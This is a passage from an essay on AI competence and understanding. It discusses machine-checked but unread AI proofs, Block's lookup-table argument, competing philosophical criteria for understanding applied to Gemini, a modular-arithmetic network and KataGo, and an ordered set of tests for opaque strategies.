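It may also be unclear whose understanding to test. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 AI systems in parallel on Navier–Stokes, and perhaps none of them ever had the whole argument at once. Human mathematics has similar cases. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London points out in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a paper with 20 authors may contain parts that only one of them understands, so nobody understands the whole.

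### Whether an unread proof is enough

Buzzard, who was speaking before the Riemann proof, thinks such papers are fine. His comparison is limited, because somebody understands each part of the 20-author paper. The four-colour theorem also differs somewhat from the Riemann case. It says that four colours are enough for any map in which neighbouring regions must differ, and mathematicians first proved it in 1976 with a computer's help. No one checked all the cases by hand, but mathematicians knew why checking them would prove the theorem. The Riemann proof, however, seems to have central steps that no person can yet explain.

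A readable paper from the same AI might not fix this. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, notes in Live Science that bad mathematicians used to be bad writers too, so readers could often tell from the writing that something was wrong. "But AI has broken that signal," he says, because a model's arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. He thinks requiring output in a formal language would solve most of this problem. It does for the truth of the theorem, but as the Navier–Stokes case shows, the formal check doesn't cover the prose that comes with the code.

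Several mathematicians think an unread proof misses much of the point of their subject. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College told the Financial Times that the role of mathematics was never just to prove results but to build structures and understand them. She also called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created. Woit argues in *Slopocalypse* that solving famous problems earns credit only as a proxy for new understanding. If so, an AI that collects solutions without explaining them does well on the proxy without adding the understanding it is meant to measure.

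Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. This seems too harsh for a proof that anyone can check. If Alpöge had waited until he understood everything, other people could not have started working on the proof, and many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis would have stayed conditional. Conrad's objection would be stronger if Alpöge had published a fluent paper and asked readers to trust it.

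In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University explains that a mathematician normally reads a proof line by line to decide whether to believe it, and by the end should also deeply understand why it is true. A computer has checked the Riemann proof, so Kontorovich can believe the result without having learned anything from it. To understand it, he says, "I have to do the work".

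## Whether an unfamiliar strategy can count as understanding

Lean can check every line of Claude's proof, but that doesn't show whether Claude understands it. The answer depends partly on what understanding requires, especially whether a system's strategy still matters once its answers are right.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that right answers are not enough. He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, because only so many sentences fit into an hour. Block imagined a huge team of programmers listing every conversation in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored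 conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

Block imagines a machine that would reply sensibly to anything, but says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant, but he has contributed nothing to them. Block concludes that two systems could behave identically in every possible conversation although only one of them is intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers.

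The system still doesn't have to work like a person. Block also imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument excludes at least one way of producing answers but leaves open how many others would be acceptable. He says the table machine lacks "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but admits that he can't say much more about this richness.

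An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. By Block's own rough estimate, the list would contain 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. This is a fair reply, but evaluators deal with real machines. Shieber (2006) argues that behaviour can be sufficient evidence if we accept statistical instead of logical proof and make a weak assumption about what is realizable. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also disputes Block's reasoning, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

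For small tasks, though, a table is easy to build. All the answers for addition with a modulus of 113 would fit into about 11 kilobytes, so a perfect score on every possible question could come from a table. The networks that learned this task also correctly answered sums left out of their training, which is evidence against a table. Language models can't store every possible conversation, but they do memorise some of their training text, so a right answer to a published exam question may not be their own, just as Jones's moves are not his.

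### Sharing people's abstractions

Beger and colleagues, who include Melanie Mitchell, want AI systems to grasp the abstractions that people use, because they expect this to help the systems generalise. A person who understands that a puzzle is about removing the top and bottom objects can probably do the same with objects of any size, shape, colour or number. They also think systems need these abstractions to explain themselves and work with people. They accept that unfamiliar reasoning is sometimes better, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences.

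Working together depends heavily on shared concepts because instructions leave much unsaid. A warehouse manager who asks a robot to remove the top and bottom boxes from each stack won't think to add that the numbers printed on the boxes are irrelevant, because another person would take that for granted. A robot that sorted by size and number, as Gemini did, might choose correctly for weeks and then pull a box from the middle of a stack, so grasping the human concept is part of the task in a job like this.

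The claim that systems generalise better when they use familiar abstractions has mixed support. In ConceptARC, o3's intended rules succeeded more often than its unintended ones, but the designers' intended rules also determined which answers counted as correct. The Pizza network gets every sum right by an unfamiliar method. A familiar abstraction is therefore some evidence that a system will generalise, but testing the system on new cases gives better evidence.

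The argument about working together would hold even for a system that generalised perfectly. But it requires people and machines to agree about cases, which they could do while using different procedures. If the robot used a strange calculation to identify the top box, the manager would have no reason to complain as long as the robot chose the right box in every stack.

### Generality without resemblance

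Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by generality, asking whether a strategy is robust and flexible enough to handle new cases. Mechanistic chauvinists conclude that a model's solution isn't general solely because its strategy differs substantially from the human one, even when the model matches or exceeds average human performance. Millière and Rathkopf summarise this view as the belief that all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds. Their own view is compatible with Block's, since a table of stored answers fails their test and his Martians could pass it.

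One objection to counting an unfamiliar strategy as understanding is that human beings are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so human cognition might seem to be the only suitable yardstick. One reply is that researchers can, and probably must, start by comparing models with people. On this view, a human ability should serve only as a guide to what to look for, an idea from the philosopher Ali Boyle, and not as a list of conditions that every competent system has to meet.

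They also insist that whether a model has a competence should be an empirical question. If the definition of a competence included the physical material that produces it in people, a silicon computer could never have it, whatever experiments showed. They therefore set physical details aside and compare algorithms.

This second reply works against someone who requires a biological brain, but not against someone who defines understanding by the human algorithm and says, for instance, that adding means carrying. The best response to that critic is that the definition wrongly excludes some people too. A person who works out 48 + 37 by moving 2 from the 37 to the 48, which makes 50 + 35, knows how to add but hasn't carried anything.

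Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers to revise their idea of a competence as they learn more about how models work, and perhaps to develop new categories for machines. This is sensible but risky, because researchers who can redefine the competence after seeing what a model does can count any failure as a success at something else. They should revise the definition between rounds of testing and then collect new evidence.

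### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models, according to what the model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. For example, a Claude model has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, as well as responding to the bridge in its input.

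State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, and can include tracking changes. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to produce legal moves, even after an opening that researchers had removed from its training data. Simple probes failed to find the board position in the model's internal activity when researchers looked for "black" and "white" discs, but succeeded when they looked for "mine" and "yours". When researchers changed the model's internal record of a disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

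Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule or procedure. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a network that stopped relying on memorised modular sums and began to compute them by rotating points on a circle.

The case that Othello-GPT understands the game rests partly on the fact that a simple probe can recover the board in a form that makes sense to a human player. But networks can also use features that simple probes miss, so the model could have represented the board even if the probe had failed. The experiments that altered discs in the model's internal record of the board are stronger evidence, because they show that the model relies on that record.

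Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel, from memorised text and crude rules of thumb to compact circuits, so they don't conclude that it understands everything it gets right. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough. In experiments on logic, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles an argument's form, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. For example, the model is less likely to accept that some apples are institutions, even when given the premises that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions.

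Millière and Rathkopf would probably see the logic experiments as a case of "mechanistic interference", their term for an auxiliary factor that hides a real competence. Beckmann and Queloz stress that we can't trust such a model as we would trust a reasoner who relies on a few principles. Both descriptions seem right, because the model has a procedure that would give the correct answer, but a user still can't count on getting that answer.

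The compactness they emphasize is useful as evidence. If one mechanism produces all the answers, testing it on some cases is informative about the rest, whereas a patchwork of narrow rules needs a separate test for each rule. Their emphasis could still look like another human preference, especially since they accept that people also use many shortcuts, and such a patchwork can be general too.

### Choosing the range

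It makes little sense to call a strategy general without saying which inputs it has to cover. A network trained to add with a modulus of 113 gets every such sum right but can't handle any other modulus. KataGo judges groups of stones extremely well in the positions that strong players reach, but badly in some other legal positions. If evaluators choose the range of inputs by what seems natural to them, their choice of questions can reintroduce the human preference that Millière and Rathkopf wanted to remove.

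Familiarity can affect which abilities people test. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro points out that people recognise intelligence in octopuses partly because octopuses can open jars and navigate mazes, which people can do too. Fish may have an excellent memory for three-dimensional space, but the usual tests don't measure it.

Human preference can also affect the conditions of a test. According to the magazine Asterisk, gibbons once seemed unable to use tools because they ignored the ones researchers put on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them easily. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar mistake with language models. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and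 feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

Questions that seem natural can also make a machine appear to understand more than it does, as ordinary games did with KataGo. A range of questions that feels natural could mislead evaluators whether they distrust unfamiliar strategies or admire them.

Choosing inputs at random doesn't solve the problem. Ninety per cent of the whole numbers below ten billion have ten digits, so a random sample would contain almost no two-digit numbers. Someone still has to decide how much sums of each length should count.

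The objection shows that a claim of competence should always state its range, but not that a system has to resemble people. Once the range and the right answers are fixed, whether a strategy gives those answers across the range is a matter of fact, and any kind of strategy can pass. Caring more about some questions than others doesn't favour one method of answering them.

How serious the problem is depends on where the right answers come from. In arithmetic and Go, the rules determine which cases are allowed and what follows in each. Calling rings unnatural doesn't excuse KataGo's errors with them, because a ring is legal and losing one can lose the game. In grammar, human judgement sets the standard, but the test is also about human usage. The objection is strongest for puzzles like ConceptARC, where several rules fit the demonstrations and the designers chose the one that seemed natural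 to them. Preferring certain answers then amounts to preferring a human rule. A model that misses the intended rule doesn't share the human abstraction, but it may still have found a general one.

If the task has explicit rules, the range of test cases should come from them. If it doesn't, the evaluator can list the changes that should make no difference, such as which number stands for which colour, and justify each one without referring to anybody's method. A search program can then pick cases within the range, whether or not they look normal. Reporting results separately for different parts of the range, such as ordinary Go positions and rings, is more informative than giving a single verdict.

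Gilestro suggests three requirements for anyone who denies that an AI system is intelligent. They should name a test that somebody could run, accept the same result as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and commit to the test before seeing the outcome. These requirements would be just as useful for people who overestimate a system's intelligence. An evaluator would still have to decide which tasks are worth testing, and that choice will always reflect someone's interests. This is harmless as long as nobody treats competence at the chosen tasks as general competence.

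### Three cases compared

The table applies the four views to three cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences, because these writers discuss only some of the cases.

| View | Gemini's colour-number rule | Pizza network | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block: not by stored answers | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Beger and colleagues: human-like abstraction | Misses the idea of top and bottom | No familiar abstraction, but people hardly need one here | Lacks an abstraction that amateurs have |
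| Millière and Rathkopf: generality | Fails when colours get new numbers | Competent for its modulus | Competent in ordinary positions, but not in all legal ones |
| Beckmann and Queloz: connections | Connects the demonstrations through an irrelevant property | Has a principle | Has many concepts, but one important principle is incomplete |

Block's argument doesn't decide any of the three cases, because none of the systems seems to look up complete answers in a table. It gives an evaluator a reason to rule out table lookup first, but little help in judging other strategies.

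The other three views all count against Gemini's rule, but they differ on what would change the verdict. Suppose Gemini had used an equally strange rule that gave the right answer however anyone numbered, resized or rearranged the shapes. Millière and Rathkopf would then have no objection to it. Beger and colleagues could still say that it wasn't the abstraction they were looking for, although it would meet a warehouse manager's needs. Beckmann and Queloz could credit Gemini with some understanding even for the rule it actually used, since it picked out separate shapes and compared their sizes, though it missed the connection that mattered.

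The Pizza network is the clearest case of an unfamiliar strategy that should count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz base their argument on the Clock account, in which the network uses true facts of geometry to replace a collection of examples with one procedure. The same reasoning applies to Pizza, which relies on a different identity. The network fills the gaps in one circle by repeating the procedure on others, so it has a single method rather than a patchwork of unrelated tricks. Its understanding is very narrow, though, and Beckmann and Queloz call this kind "crystallized" because it was fixed when training ended. Unlike a pupil who had grasped clock arithmetic, the network couldn't switch from a 12-hour clock to a 10-hour one.

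The views differ most on KataGo. It is more competent than any person in normal games, but it has a serious gap if the range is every legal position, as the rules suggest. Beger and colleagues' expectation that human abstractions help with generalisation fits this case well, because an amateur's idea of a captured group works for a ring of any size. But the idea helps because it is general, and an unfamiliar idea that covered every ring would work equally well. The tiers allow a more precise verdict than "KataGo understands Go" or "KataGo doesn't". It has a great deal of knowledge about good moves but has not fully connected it to the rule for capturing groups.

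Generality over a stated range is therefore the best main criterion of the four. The other three are still useful. Block's example shows the risk of relying on small or public tests, shared abstractions matter when people have to give instructions, and the tiers help describe partial competence.

### Tests for strategies people can't read

Evaluators can learn a lot about a system without being able to follow its strategy. Gilestro describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugary reward. When the observers later took their turn without the demonstrator, they rolled the closest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen the demonstrator move. A bee that only copied what it saw would have chosen the distant ball, so the experiment counts against plain copying. Reaching that conclusion did not require knowing how a bee's brain solves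 the problem.

A less familiar test measures description length, the number of bits needed to write down a strategy and correct its errors. The 11-kilobyte table of modular sums is far longer than a program that adds and takes the remainder. Beckmann and Queloz report that networks typically become simpler by measures of this kind when they move from memorising to a general method. But a short strategy can also be wrong, like the program that never carries, which has a shorter description than the column adder.

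The six tests in this table require different amounts of insight into a strategy. Teaching, searching for failures and formally checking answers require none. Testing on varied instances requires rival rules to compare, but the evaluator can make these up. A causal intervention requires an account of at least one part of the strategy, and description length requires a way to measure or compress the network.

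| Test | What it can establish | How it can mislead | Case that shows this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied instances | Which of several rival rules fits the system's answers | The change may create a new difficulty | GPT-5.2 did worse when symbols replaced digits, perhaps because the grids became harder to read |
| Search for failures | That a particular weakness exists | A weak search may find nothing | Retrained KataGo versions resisted the old attack but lost to new ones |
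| Causal intervention | That changing one part changes the answers as predicted | The change may work by a route the system doesn't normally use | A "carry" signal changed Llama's sums, although deleting it hardly affected accuracy |
| Description length | That a compact method can account for the answers | A short method may be wrong, and a good one may look complicated in the wrong terms | Networks for modular multiplication seemed to have no clear pattern until researchers used discrete logarithms |
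| Teaching another agent | That a learner can get something useful for new cases from the system's examples | The learner may improve through practice or learn a different idea | Grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's moves, but there was no control group |
| Formal checking | That a precisely stated result is true | People may care about a different statement or argument | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code contain different proofs |

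### An order for the tests

The evaluator should first write down the task, the range of inputs and the results that would count as failure. For the opaque adder, the range might be all pairs of whole numbers with up to 50 digits, with every length counting equally. Giving people the same questions in the same format also helps. If they do badly too, the format may be an auxiliary factor.

The evaluator should next check answers formally or automatically wherever possible, because this takes little effort and removes any doubt about which answers are right. An ordinary calculator program can check every answer the adder gives. For a mathematical proof, the evaluator should also compare the formal statement with the question people wanted to answer.

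The evaluator should then test varied instances, since they expose many shortcuts with little effort. For the adder, these would include sums with no carries, sums with one, and sums like 99,999 + 1, where the carry passes through every column. If the system fails, the evaluator should try to remove possible obstacles before concluding that it lacks the competence. If it passes, a search program can look for harder cases. The search should be more thorough when mistakes would be serious, and it should try to exploit the system's own responses, as KataGo's adversary did. When it finds a failure, the evaluator can retrain the system on a few examples and test it on others of the same type. Success on the new ones would suggest that the system has learned something general, which KataGo mostly had not.

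Looking inside the system makes sense only once the evaluator knows which successes and failures an account of its strategy has to explain. Description length can help distinguish a compact method from a large store of answers. Causal interventions can test particular parts, and the evaluator should use the account to predict the results before making the changes. The evaluator should also delete the part being tested to check that the system normally needs it. Outsiders assessing a commercial model may have to skip this stage and limit their conclusions to the model's behaviour.

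Teaching can come last because it takes the most time and works best with examples that earlier tests have shown to be important. It also needs a control group, which the grandmasters' lessons lacked. If the taught group does better than the control group, people have learned something useful, even if their new idea isn't exactly the system's. The system may still be competent if the taught group does no better.
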